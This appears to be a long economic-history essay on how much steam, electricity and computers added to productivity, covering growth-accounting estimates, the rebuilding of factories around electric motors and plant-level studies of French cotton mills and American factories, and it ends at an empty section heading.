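Crafts tested the theory by recalculating steam's contribution for industry alone. Capital deepening in stationary engines added 0.09 points a year to industrial labour productivity growth in 1800–30, 0.18 in 1830–70 and 0.39 in 1870–1910. The contribution more than doubled in the period when steam was supposedly spent. (In the working paper all three figures are about half as large, so their upward direction is more certain than their size.)

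Across the whole economy, stationary steam engines contributed slightly more to growth after 1870 than before, even though total factor productivity in steam power grew half as fast, at 1.7% a year instead of 3.5%. This was because the slower improvement applied to far more engines. It suggests that a core's contribution can hold up for decades after its best years of improvement. It doesn't show that the contribution would have held up without any improvement, because the cost of a horsepower halved between 1870 and 1910, and many owners must have bought engines as a result.

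### Electricity

Crafts (2002) estimated that electricity added 0.54 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1899 and 1929, about a quarter of the total. Capital deepening accounted for 0.24 points and productivity gains in the electrical industries for 0.06. The remaining 0.24 came from spillovers, mainly from factories redesigned around electric motors. Taken at face value, these complementary improvements to factories contributed four times as much as measured productivity gains in the core.

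The spillovers fall almost entirely in the 1920s. Crafts (2001) put electricity's contribution to growth in that decade at 0.98 percentage points a year, of which 0.7 came from spillovers. He took the spillover figure from David and Wright, who had compared industries and found that productivity accelerated most where factories adopted individual motors fastest. Their result implied that the motors added 2.4 points a year to productivity growth in manufacturing. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so this comes to 0.7 points for the whole economy.

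In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) repeated the exercise with better data, covering more industries and allowing for the rapid rise in workers' schooling, whose effect older studies had partly counted as technical progress. They put spillovers in the 1920s at 0.16 points a year, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. Adding productivity gains in the electrical industries brings the total to 0.23 points, or 14% of total factor productivity growth in that decade. (This leaves out capital deepening, so it is not comparable with the 0.98.) They advise caution about the spillover estimates. Both studies compare industries, and those that bought many motors may also have been better managed.

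Bakker and colleagues could not detect any spillover from electric motors in the 1930s, although factories were still installing them. Rebuilding factories may have produced a gain that lasted about a decade and then ran out, or the spillover in the 1930s may have been too small to show up in their data.

Total factor productivity in the power utilities grew by 5.3% a year over 1899–1929, one of the fastest rates in the economy, but by only 2.4% a year in the 1920s. The largest spillovers came in that decade, after the utilities' fastest improvement was over. This is the best sign in the national accounts that complements can yield gains late, when improvement in the core is slowing. The core was still improving, however, since power kept getting cheaper to produce and productivity growth in electrical machinery manufacturing rose to 3.5% a year.

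### Computers

Crafts reports Oliner and Sichel's estimates for information technology in the United States, which are larger than any he found for steam. Information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 1974–90, 0.87 in 1991–95 and 1.79 in 1996–2001. The last figure was nearly three quarters of labour productivity growth in that period.

Much of the contribution came directly from improvement in the core. From 1974 to 1990, rising productivity in making the equipment contributed 0.27 of the 0.68 points. Total factor productivity grew by about 11% a year in computer manufacturing and 31% a year in semiconductors, rates that no steam engine builder or power company approached. Bakker and colleagues cite a later estimate that industries producing information technology accounted for 54% of American total factor productivity growth outside farming from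 1974 to 2012.

The other 0.41 points, from capital deepening, also depended on better hardware. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so if a firm replaces a computer with one twice as powerful at the same price, the accounts record roughly twice as much computer capital. An improvement in the core is then recorded as additional investment. Crafts adjusts steam engines for quality only roughly, by measuring them in horsepower. He estimates that the full adjustment for computers raises each of the two parts by a little under 0.1 points, based on a comparison with British statistics, which did not fully adjust. Without it, the contribution in 1974–90 would be about 0.5 points, still above steam's highest contribution.

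These estimates leave out spillovers from computers, where gains from new business practices would mostly appear. They are therefore little help in estimating how much more value computers would have gained if processors had stopped improving in, say, 1990. None of the three technologies provides an example of a large contribution to national growth from a core that had stopped improving, but three cases are too few to conclude that it cannot happen.

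### What growth would have been with a fixed core

Growth accounting measures the productivity growth that occurred. We cannot use it to determine how fast productivity would have grown if the core technology had stopped improving, because the accounts contain no estimate of what people would have done instead.

Subtracting the gain from cheaper steam does not solve this. If steam engines had stopped improving in 1850, Britain would have lost the 0.06 points a year that cheaper steam added over the next twenty years. It would also have lost part of the 0.06 points that came from additional engines, since some owners who bought engines when a horsepower cost £8 a year would not have bought them at £13.4.

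Nobody knows how large that part is, but the plateau allows a rough guess. If steam power per worker had grown by 3.9% a year, as it did when the cost was constant, and engines had earned 0.5% to 1.2% of national income, they would have added 0.02 to 0.05 percentage points a year, or between a sixth and two fifths of the 0.12 points they actually added. This guess leaves out any complements that people might have invented for the old engine.

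The estimates also depend on what investors would otherwise have done with their money. Oliner and Sichel's method counts all the capital that embodies a technology as part of its contribution, as if that money would otherwise have gone uninvested. In his work on American railways, the economic historian Robert Fogel argued instead that the money would have earned a normal return elsewhere, so only the gain in total factor productivity should count. By this standard, steam engines contributed 0.001 points a year on the plateau instead of 0.02. Under Fogel's rule, any core with constant performance and a constant real price contributes nothing, however many people adopt it, unless there are spillovers. Crafts suspects that many economists would put the truth somewhere between the two methods. For a fixed core, the choice of method matters more than any detail of the data, because the accounts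 can measure little besides diffusion.

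## How factories were rebuilt around the electric motor

According to growth accounts, a large part of what electricity added to American productivity came from redesigned factories. The energy researcher Warren Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the redesign from what the engineers who carried it out reported in trade journals and at meetings of technical societies. Factory owners first used one large motor to turn the shafts and belts they already had. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor, and finally each machine. The single large motor did little more than lower the cost of power, and most of the gain came when each machine had its own motor. That arrangement became common only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first factory motor.

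### One motor for the old shafts

Before electricity, a waterwheel or steam engine turned line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts linked the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and more belts linked those to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. Belts running through holes in the ceilings carried power to the upper floors. Fire could spread through the same holes, so owners often enclosed the belts in costly towers.

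All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were working. When a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped, and an engine failure could stop the whole factory. Workers spent a good deal of time on upkeep, since a large plant might have thousands of feet of shafting and belts to align and thousands of oilers to fill.

Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. Early on, the motor usually replaced the steam engine and the rest of the system stayed the same. When F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor, visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, he found the motors in the basement beside the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms. This arrangement, called electric line shaft drive, did not improve machine placement or materials handling, and a broken shaft still stopped a whole room.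 But printers and textile makers valued the motor's steady speed and cleanliness.

Most owners compared steam and electric power on cost. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) quotes an 1891 lecture that gives $6 per horsepower per month as a common charge for electric power, or about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Small steam engines burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and large ones as little as 1.5 pounds. A small workshop could therefore save money by buying electricity from a large station, and it no longer had to pay someone to tend a boiler. Large factories generally kept their steam engines unless they could bring in cheap water power by wire, as the Taftville mill did.

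### Motors for groups of machines

In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding argued that electricity should carry power around the factory as well as to it. He proposed giving each group of machines its own motor and short line shaft, an arrangement later called group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first to do this on a large scale. It had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor, in perhaps 40 shops. As manufacturers gained experience, they got rid of countershafts and shortened the line shafts, which came down to 30 to 50 feet in many machine shops.

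Short shafts could point in almost any direction, which gave architects more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a plan that would have been very awkward with belts. Managers could group machines for related operations in one specialized shop. Many owners moved the steam plant to the basement or a separate building, which freed floor space for production. Floors and walls no longer needed holes for belts, so fire spread less easily and many manufacturers paid lower insurance premiums. A broken shaft now stopped only one shop, and a department could work overtime without turning the shafts in the rest of the factory.

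The energy savings were small. In the old factories, turning the shafts had taken between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Group drive typically cut coal use by only 20 to 25%, because the remaining shafts still caused friction and the generators, wires and motors also wasted some power. By Devine's figures, energy for driving machinery was usually between 0.5 and 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving on a 3% share came to only 0.75% of that cost.

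Some owners already wanted more than cheap power. In 1893 a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, accepted General Electric's proposal for group drive, although it was the most expensive bid. The motors hung from the ceiling, took up no floor space and, unlike direct-current motors, did not throw sparks into air full of lint.

### A motor on every machine

Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Factories could then place machines in the order of the work, which shortened the route that materials took. Without belts overhead, cranes could run almost anywhere. One speaker at an engineers' meeting in 1895 said that moving work in and out of machines often took longer than cutting it. Workers could also carry portable power tools to a large workpiece, such as a locomotive, instead of moving it.

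Factory buildings could also be lighter because roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, and some new factories had skylights where belts would once have blocked the light. A failed motor stopped only one machine. Firms could add a department without rehanging shafts or stopping work in the existing departments.

Some of the gain came from the motor itself and did not depend on reorganizing the factory. Belts slipped under heavy loads, and with two or three pulleys they could drive a machine at only a few speeds, so machines often ran slower than they could have. A machine with its own motor held its speed better, and the operator could often change the speed without leaving the work.

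The United States Government Printing Office was an early adopter of individual motors. Its chief electrician reported in 1899 that 13 presses used 0.553 watt-hours per impression when a single motor drove them all, and 0.485 when each had its own. With only five presses running, the shared motor used more than 0.83 watt-hours per impression, while the individual motors still used 0.485. He considered the power savings insignificant compared with the 15% increase in output, which he valued at $45,000. The office also found room for forty more presses in the same building.

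Other plants reported larger gains. A cotton manufacturer in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, said its production rose by more than 25%. In 1901 Crocker summed up such reports, saying that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric driving even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

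These figures are probably too high for a typical factory. Some of the people who spoke at such meetings sold electrical equipment, and a manufacturer whose conversion had failed had little reason to describe it there. Most of the estimates also compare a plant with its own past, when other things may have been different. But the reports agree about where the gain came from, and nearly all date from 1895 to 1904, before most of the improvement in motors and most of the fall in power prices. Some factories evidently gained a lot with the core technology as it stood around 1900.

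### Why most factories waited

The table gives Devine's figures for the capacity of the equipment that drove machinery in American factories, along with shares calculated from them.

| Year | Engines, turbines and waterwheels driving machines directly (million horsepower) | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Motors' share of the total | Share of motor capacity running on purchased power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
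| 1899 | 9.4 | 0.5 | under 5% | 37% |
| 1909 | 14.0 | 4.6 | 25% | 36% |
| 1919 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 53% | 57% |
| 1929 | 9.3 | 33.8 | 78% | 64% |

Between 1909 and 1919 manufacturers more than tripled their motor capacity but gave up hardly any of their older equipment. In the 1920s the amount of older equipment fell by a third. This pattern fits the explanation for the delay that Paul David published in 1990 and later repeated with Wright. They argued that the old plants were still too serviceable to replace.

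Suppose an old factory costs $80,000 a year to run, and a new electric one could make the same goods for $65,000 a year but would cost $200,000 to build. At 10% interest, building it adds $20,000 a year, for a total of $85,000, so the owner keeps the old factory. A competitor without a factory has to build one either way. If an old-style factory also costs $200,000 to build, its total would be $100,000 a year, so the competitor builds the electric one. The first owner will do the same when the old plant wears out. A reorganization can therefore be well known and clearly better, yet take as long to spread as buildings take to wear out.

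Owners who did not rebuild could still add motors. David (2000) points out in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that group drive often supplemented the shafts and belts without replacing them. A factory that did this spent more on capital but kept its old layout and ways of moving materials.

Machine tools were an obstacle, as well as old buildings. In 1901 toolmakers did not generally build machines for direct connection to a motor, and on some machines unit drive performed only slightly better than belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products. One engineer called that year for "a complete re-design of present machine tools", but a 1928 textbook described built-in motors only as a trend. The redesign of machine tools, an important complement to the motor, was therefore still incomplete more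 than thirty years after engineers began to discuss unit drive.

Engineers also disagreed about whether unit drive was worth having. Its motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same machines, because each had to meet its own machine's peak demand, and the peaks in a group rarely coincided. As late as 1926, an engineer at General Electric thought it was difficult to say which system was better without knowing all the operating conditions, though he believed most new installations used unit drive by then.

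Nobody collected full statistics on which factories used which system, so Devine infers the date of the change to unit drive from the technical literature, the design of machine tools, the growth of the electric utilities and the average size of motors. The evidence from motor size is rather weak. Dividing total capacity by average size gives about 1.4 million factory motors in 1919 and 3.5 million in 1929, but the average motor shrank by only about a tenth, so many of the new motors may still have driven groups of machines.

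David notes that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it passes the halfway mark of adoption, so the largest effect would have come late even without these obstacles. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, the number of conversions per year peaks at about that point. By then, earlier conversions have lowered total costs, so the same saving is a larger percentage of the remaining costs. Electric motors reached half of factory drive capacity shortly before 1920. Later statistical work on individual factories found that local gains came quickly, which suggests that most of the delay came before a plant converted.

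David does not think the timetable of electrification applies to other technologies. He thinks close numerical resemblances between the spread of electric motors and that of computers are probably coincidental, because the pace depends on private decisions and public policy.

### The surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after three decades in which it had grown by less than 1%. The gain over the decade was 76%, compared with 22% for the private economy as a whole. David and Wright found that growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, all except transportation equipment, which had already had an exceptional decade. Something must have affected nearly all of manufacturing, and electric power is an obvious candidate.

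Capital per unit of output rose in all 17 major industry groups between 1899 and 1909 and in 12 of them over the next decade, but in the 1920s it fell in all but two. Unit drive could well have this effect, because it made heavy shafting unnecessary, allowed lighter buildings and kept machines busy for more of the day. Output per unit of capital also rose more in the industries that electrified more. A survey of factories published in 1934 found that rearranging machines had widely reduced the cost of handling materials, partly because work no longer had to travel back and forth across the floor.

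But much else changed in American factories in the same years. With mass immigration at an end, real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade before. Workers changed jobs less often, and employers became more selective. The Ford Motor Company had openly explained its assembly-line methods to other manufacturers, and the methods spread rapidly. Business conditions favoured investment in new plants. David and Wright (2003) conclude in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that the effect of a new technology typically depends on such coincidences of timing.

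If every American factory had switched to unit drive during the 1920s and gained 30%, the upper figure in Crocker's usual range, the switch would, on this rough calculation, explain well under half of the 76% rise in manufacturing productivity. David and Wright's comparison of industries gives a similar answer, since their estimate that the motors added 2.4 percentage points a year compounds to about 27% over a decade. Factories built from scratch in the 1920s may have gained more than the converted plants of 1900, which would raise the figure. But many factories had not switched by 1929, others had switched before 1919, and the early reports were probably too favourable, all of which would lower it.

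The rest is harder to divide, and some of it may be indivisible. Higher wages made labour-saving layouts more profitable, and the new layouts let firms afford higher wages. If neither change would have gone as far without the other, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. Factory records are good evidence of how motors raised output, but they don't include a comparable group of factories that had motors or higher wages but not both.

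Britain is loosely comparable to America, because its factories had electrified about as far by the end of the 1930s and its wages had also jumped after the First World War. David and Wright report that British manufacturing productivity grew by 1.9% a year in 1924–37, up from 0.6% before the war. Capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group, much as in America. The same core technology therefore produced a similar pattern of gains, but the gains were much smaller. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience of adapting to high wages, and that American high schools supplied more workers who could learn new routines. Britain had also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency, so the gap wasn't due to management and schooling alone.

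Growth in American manufacturing productivity fell back to about 2% a year in 1929–37, even though electric motors continued to spread and reached 86% of drive capacity by 1939. The gain from rebuilding factories may have run out after about a decade, but the Depression could also have caused the slowdown, and 2% was still more than twice the rate before 1919.

### How much the motor and its power supply improved

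The core technology changed during these decades, some parts much more than others. The principle of the motor changed least. *Evolution of induction motors* (Browning, 1997) describes the induction motor, which Nikola Tesla invented in the 1880s, as basically unchanged a century later. Its weight and price per horsepower changed a great deal over that century.

Westinghouse began selling the induction motor in 1892. It ran on alternating current and was smaller, lighter and considerably cheaper than a direct-current motor of the same power. It also produced no sparks and needed very little attention. After 1900 it replaced direct-current motors in many industrial uses, according to a catalogue record at Ingenium, which runs Canada's national science museums. A cheaper and stronger cast rotor and a sealed bearing followed in 1925, according to the same record. The motor's main drawback was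 that operators could not easily vary its speed. This became less of a problem as factories adopted specialized machine tools that worked within a narrow range of speeds, so new complements made a cheaper version of the core technology usable.

Better motor efficiency could have contributed very little. According to Devine's figures, typical motors of 1900–1920 already turned 77 to 90% of the electricity they received into mechanical power at full load. Even if energy made up 3% of a factory's total costs, replacing motors that were 77% efficient with perfect ones would have cut that total by only about 0.7%.

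Electricity became far cheaper. David reports that its real price fell by 1.3% a year in 1892–1902, by 6.8% a year over the following decade and by 10% a year in 1912–20. With the 1892 price set at 100, these rates imply about 88 in 1902, 43 in 1912 and 19 in 1920. The last period includes wartime inflation, so part of the fall probably came from regulated electricity rates lagging behind other prices. Between 1899 and 1948, the real price fell by an average of about 7% a year.

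Cheaper power saved little for a factory that already had power. If energy made up 3% of the factory's total costs in 1912, the fall in price by 1920 cut that total by about 1.7%. This saving is small compared with a 20 or 30% rise in output, so cheaper power is unlikely to have determined whether rebuilding was profitable.

Access to power probably mattered more than its price. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, and many small firms could not afford a power plant. Some rented floor space in large buildings where the landlord supplied power from a shaft. As utilities expanded, these firms could buy electricity for the first time, and a company building a new factory no longer had to build a power plant too. Some utilities also supplied expertise. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and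 installation free of charge, because the gains from unit drive did not come automatically.

The price of motors also mattered, because unit drive needed many times as much motor capacity. If motors and power had stayed as they were in 1901, at the same real prices, a large manufacturer could still have generated its own electricity and rebuilt when its old plant wore out. The early reports suggest that it would often have gained a good deal. Rebuilding would have been much harder for small firms without a power plant and for shops with many small machines. A halt in 1901 would probably have reduced the total gain mainly by limiting how many factories benefited, and less by shrinking the benefit to each.

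## Statistical studies of individual factories

The engineers' reports on electric motors lacked a comparison group, but economists have since compared hundreds of plants at a time, including some that had no need to reorganize. In French cotton spinning, learning how to organize a mill took about thirty years, and few of the early mills lasted that long. American factories seem to have gained from electricity much sooner, if they could get it cheaply.

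### French cotton mills after mechanization

Before mechanization, French spinners, mostly women, worked at home and spun one thread at a time. The British spinning machines of the 1760s and 1770s spun many threads at once, but most of them needed water power and close supervision, so the work moved into mills. French manufacturers knew the machines well by 1800, but nobody, even in Britain, had yet settled how to lay out a mill for them.

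Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, used government surveys to compare 340 French spinning mills in 1806 with 528 in about 1840. Every mill surveyed had already mechanized, because hand spinners worked at home. The surveys therefore exclude the initial gain from replacing hand spinning with machines and cover only later gains, whereas most data on new technologies mix the two.

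Between the 1806 and 1840 surveys, revenue per worker, adjusted for general prices, rose by 82%, measured as a difference in logarithms. The average mill's revenue per worker was therefore about 2.3 times as high in 1840 as in 1806, which is growth of 2.4% a year. Treating the 82% as an ordinary percentage would understate the annual rate, giving about 1.8%.

The study compares cotton with metallurgy and paper milling, which gained 68% and 33% on the same logarithmic scale. Both industries had operated in plants for centuries. They also adopted new British technology in these years, such as coal-fired furnaces and a paper-forming machine, but could fit it into their existing layouts.

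| Industry | Average growth in output per worker | Growth at the 10th percentile | Growth at the 90th percentile | Plants that survived to about 1840 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning, from 1806 | 2.4% a year | 3.9% | 1.0% | 5% |
| Metallurgy, from 1811 | 2.4% a year | 2.2% | 3.0% | 38% |
| Paper milling, from 1794 | 0.7% a year | 0.7% | 0.5% | 12% |

Average output per worker grew only slightly faster in cotton than in metallurgy, but cotton's growth came mainly from the disappearance of its least productive mills, while the best mills improved only modestly. In 1806 a mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2. In the other two industries, plants across the whole range improved together.

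Hardly any bad cotton mills became good ones; they closed, and better mills opened elsewhere. Of the French communes (municipalities) with a single cotton mill in 1806, only 13% still had one around 1840, compared with 53% for metallurgy and 25% for paper. A mill with the wrong shape was apparently of little use even to a new owner in the same trade.

Juhász and colleagues also studied the dimensions of 59 mills. They measured each mill's "squareness", its shorter side divided by its longer one, so a mill 40 metres long and 20 metres wide scores 0.5. Mills from before 1820 scored anywhere from 0.1 to 1 and had up to seven floors, with little apparent pattern. Later mills clustered around three floors and a score of 0.5. Tall buildings were a fire hazard, and moderately long ones suited the rows of machines. Mills close to the later standard were also the most likely to survive until the 1840s.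 The sample is small and probably favours large mills with good records, so it may leave out some of the worst early designs.

Half of the mills in the 1806 survey were about three years old or less, and the younger ones produced 78% more per worker than the older ones. (The study gives 58%, again in logarithms.) If experience with the machines had mattered most, the older mills should have been ahead. Newer mills tended to have newer machines, but they kept a lead of at least 64% when the economists controlled separately for the type of machine, the number of spindles per worker and the size of the mill. By 1840, newer mills no longer had a lead.

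In 1806 mills were also more productive if they were near one of the country's best mills, even when compared only with others in the same *département*. By 1840 this link was less than a fifth as strong. Owners seem to have learned by copying their neighbours and hiring the engineers who had built the good mills, until good mill design was common knowledge.

To explain why so many early mills did so badly with machines that worked well elsewhere, the economists use a model in which a single mistake can ruin an otherwise sound mill. Suppose that a mill's output depends on its layout, power supply and management, with the scores for each multiplied together. A mill that gets each of them 90% right reaches 73% of its potential (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If its layout is only 30% right and the other two stay at 90%, it reaches 24%.

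They add that an owner who understood this had a reason to wait and let others make the mistakes. If the core technology stopped improving, the owner would still have that reason to wait, but would no longer have a reason to hold out for a better machine.

### How much of the French gain came from reorganization

The spinning machines kept improving, so the core technology was not fixed. In *After the great inventions*, Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) combined 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery in the United Kingdom with other records of output. They estimate that daily output per worker on the mule, the most versatile of the machines, rose almost sixfold between the 1790s and the early 1830s. The average mule had 76% more spindles, each worker tended 39% more mules, and each spindle produced 140% more yarn (1.76 × 1.39 × 2.40 = 5.9). Most of the increase came from bigger,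 faster machines that needed less attention.

A sixfold rise is far more than the French mills achieved, but the British figure measures the length of yarn produced in spinning alone, while the French figure measures revenue across the whole mill. If yarn became cheaper relative to other goods, as it did in Britain, the French figure understates the growth in yarn per worker. The timing also differs. *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning*, which draws on the records of fourteen firms, finds that output grew fastest among mule spinners between 1790 and 1815, partly before the French survey of 1806. Even so, better machines could in principle account for all of the average French gain, so the case for reorganization rests on the disappearance of the worst mills.

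Average growth rates across industries are weak evidence of how much reorganization contributed to cotton's growth, because the estimate depends heavily on the comparison industry. Reorganization added less than 0.1 percentage points a year if metallurgy shows how fast cotton would have grown without any need to reorganize, but 1.7 points, or about 70% of cotton's total growth, if paper milling is used instead.

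The spread within cotton spinning allows a better guess. If the best mills in 1806 were already well organized, their growth of 1.0% a year reflects better machines, and the other 1.4 points of average growth came from the rest of the industry catching up with them. Better organization would then account for nearly 60% of the gain. With machines fixed at their 1806 performance, output per worker would still have risen by about 60% in 34 years, compared with the actual rise of about 130%.

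This guess is probably closer to an upper limit than a central estimate, because some of the weak mills were weak for other reasons. In 1806, 76 mills still used the spinning jenny, the oldest machine, and they produced about 47% less per worker than the others. The worst mills still account for most of the growth when the economists leave out the jenny mills or adjust for spindles per worker. But when they compare mills only within the same region, productivity grew a little under twice as fast at the bottom as at the top, instead of almost four times as fast, so some of the catching up was between regions. The guess could instead be too low if the best mills also kept improving their organization.

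The French mills suggest that an industry can still gain a great deal after its core technology stops improving. No wholly new type of spinning machine spread before the 1840s, yet the industry kept finding better ways to use the existing types for three decades. How it achieved these gains is rather discouraging, because almost none of the firms that began the search were still there at the end.

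### Cheap power and energy-hungry industries

Electricity offers a different test, because most American factories already existed when it arrived. In *Powering Up Productivity* (2020), Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues studied its effects between 1890 and 1940. Their census data gave averages for each industry in each of the larger urban counties, such as flour milling in one county, not figures for individual factories.

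Their method relies on two differences that did not depend on how well anyone managed a factory. Some industries needed far more power than others, which the economists measured by horsepower per unit of output in 1890, before electric motors had spread. Some counties were also near a hydroelectric plant, which mattered because early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost. The economists counted a county as near if its centre was within 70 kilometres of a plant on a 1912 census map, because the benefit in price and use seemed to end at that distance.

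Suppose, as an invented example, that output per worker in flour milling, which uses a lot of power, grows by 30% near a hydroelectric plant and by 18% far from one. In clothing, which uses little power, it grows by 15% and 13%. The gap between the two industries is then 15 points near the plant and 5 points far from it, and the 10-point difference is the estimated effect of cheap electricity. A local boom doesn't distort this estimate because it raises growth in both industries there, and neither does a new flour-milling machine that spreads nationwide, because it raises growth in milling both near the plant and far from it.

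Fiszbein and colleagues compared an industry at the 75th percentile of power use with one at the 25th. By 1900, the industry that used more power had gained an extra 4% in output per worker if it was near hydropower. This advantage grew to about 10 or 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. It did not exist in 1880, so these places had probably not favoured industries that used a lot of power all along.

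Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, power-intensive industries near hydropower also had more capital per worker, fewer craftsmen, more low-skilled production workers and a wider range of occupations. Even earlier, by 1895, a tenth of manufacturing patents mentioned electricity. Many complements therefore arrived along with cheap power, without the decades of delay that the usual account suggests.

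The result for 1920 is more secure than the one for 1900. Electric motors still drove only a small part of American machinery in 1900, which makes a 4% gain that year harder to credit. The map also dates from 1912, and some of its plants may not have existed in 1900. When the economists used a list of 44 plants that did exist by 1900, the estimates became much noisier and showed a gain only by 1920.

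Another difficulty is that the census recorded the value of output rather than its quantity, so a firm that raised its prices would look more productive. Fiszbein and colleagues found that output per worker rose early in places and industries with large firms. Where firms were small, output and jobs increased, but output per worker did not rise significantly until 1940. They suggest that large firms kept more of the saving as profit by raising their markups. If so, part of the 10% gain consists of higher margins, and goods produced per worker rose by less than that.

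The estimated effect is also surprisingly large. The study's estimates imply that 1% more electric horsepower per dollar of value added went with 1.5% higher output per worker. Energy was too small a part of factories' costs for extra power alone to explain a gain of this size. Reorganization could explain the rest, and so could some other advantage of being near hydropower that particularly helped industries that used a lot of power.

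### Cotton mills in North Carolina

The American manufacturing census's returns for individual factories no longer exist for the years when most factories electrified. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, instead used the annual reports of North Carolina's labour department, which listed each factory separately. The reports cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, when the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%.

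Damron followed the same mills over time and compared those that electrified with those that had not yet electrified. This controls for lasting differences between mills, such as a better site or a more talented owner. After a mill electrified, its output per worker rose by about 10% relative to the others, and its total factor productivity by about 9%. A mill's earlier productivity did not predict when it would electrify, so the gains probably don't reflect better mills electrifying first. Other changes made in the same year, such as hiring a new manager, could still distort the estimates.

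Electrified mills used about 12% more horsepower and 7% more spindles per worker. These increases explain little of the gain in output per worker, because total factor productivity, which accounts for both, rose almost as much. Damron found no sign that the mills made better cloth or ran more night shifts. The arrangement of the machines is therefore the most likely explanation, though the reports contain no floor plans to confirm it.

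A further comparison supports this explanation. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills with none, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water power produced only about 1% more, a difference that could be due to chance. A mill that kept its old engine probably kept its old layout too. However, the comparison is between different mills, so better-run firms may have been more likely to convert fully.

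In other industries the gains were larger. Damron matched 1,140 factories outside textiles between 1915 and 1920, and those that electrified raised their output per worker by about 25%. When all electrified factories are compared with all others, the difference is nearly 50%, even after adjusting for size, capital, power and share of women workers. Damron attributes the gap between the two estimates to new factories, which could build around the motor from the start, while old ones had to adapt. Some of the gap may also exist because better firms chose electricity.

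A 10% gain in cotton mills is well below the 20 to 30% that engineers reported around 1900, which suggests that the early reports described unusually successful plants. Cotton mills may also have had less to gain than machine shops, because cotton had already moved in a steady flow from machine to machine for a century.

The core technology was still improving while North Carolina's mills electrified, as power became cheaper and motors got better throughout the period. Damron's method only partly accounts for this. It compares electrified mills with others in the same year, but it averages the gain over early and late adopters. The average therefore does not show whether mills gained as much from the motors of 1905 as from those of 1925, or how soon the gain followed electrification.

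### Slow nationally, fast locally

Fiszbein and colleagues' data show both these early gains and the long delay that David attributed to factories replacing their old buildings, although the two appear to conflict. When they compared industries that used a lot of power with industries that used little, without accounting for location, they found no significant gain until 1930, much as earlier researchers had. The early gains appeared only when they separated places near hydropower from the rest. They conclude that electricity brought gains slowly in the country as a whole but quickly wherever it was cheap, and that the main obstacle was its price and availability.

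Suppose a country has 1,000 equal factories. In one case, electricity raises a factory's output by 10% as soon as power lines reach it, and the lines reach 100 factories by 1900 and the rest by 1930. In the other, all 1,000 factories have cheap power in 1900 but need thirty years to learn how to use it, so the gain in each grows from 1% to 10%. National output follows much the same path in both cases, rising from 1% higher in 1900 to 10% higher in 1930.

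Now suppose that the power network and the price of electricity had frozen in 1900. In the first version, the national gain stays at 1%, because the other 900 factories never get cheap power. In the second it still reaches 10%. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right, American history was closer to the first version. Much of the gain that economists have credited to slow reorganization around the motor then depended on cheaper power and longer transmission lines, which are improvements in the core. (Power companies could still have built more plants with the technology of 1900. That would have been diffusion, and good hydropower sites were limited.)

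The North Carolina evidence somewhat limits this conclusion. Factories there were more likely to electrify if they were within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, but their existing equipment also mattered. Mills that already had water power, which cost little to run, were slower to electrify than mills that burned coal. After 1915 new mills overwhelmingly chose electricity, well ahead of the older ones. Of the 136 mills that entered after 1919, only 19 did not use it. Three of those had taken over an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electrified. The contrast between regions is similar. In 1929 purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but only 41% in those of Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

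David was therefore right that serviceable old plants held electricity back, at least in cotton. The newer studies cast doubt on the idea that a factory also had to wait a long time for its gain after switching.

The surge of the 1920s fits neither explanation very well. If it had come mainly from cheap power reaching the rest of the country, industries that used a lot of power but were far from hydropower should have caught up with those nearby, but the advantage of being near stayed at about 11% from 1920 to 1940. One possible reason is that electricity prices still differed widely between places as late as 1947. Another is that the surge came from something that helped factories everywhere, such as better layouts or higher wages, which a comparison between places cannot detect. The study therefore doesn't rule out reorganization in the decade when the growth accounts find most of it.

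French mill owners probably learned so much more slowly than American factory owners because they had to commit to a building before anyone knew which shape was best, and could rarely afford a second attempt. An American owner could usually put motors into a working factory, see whether they helped, and move the machines again. When a technology's core has stopped improving, most of the remaining gain may come within a few years of adoption if users can cheaply undo their mistakes, but otherwise it has to wait for new firms.

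## Tests of new software on old computer hardware

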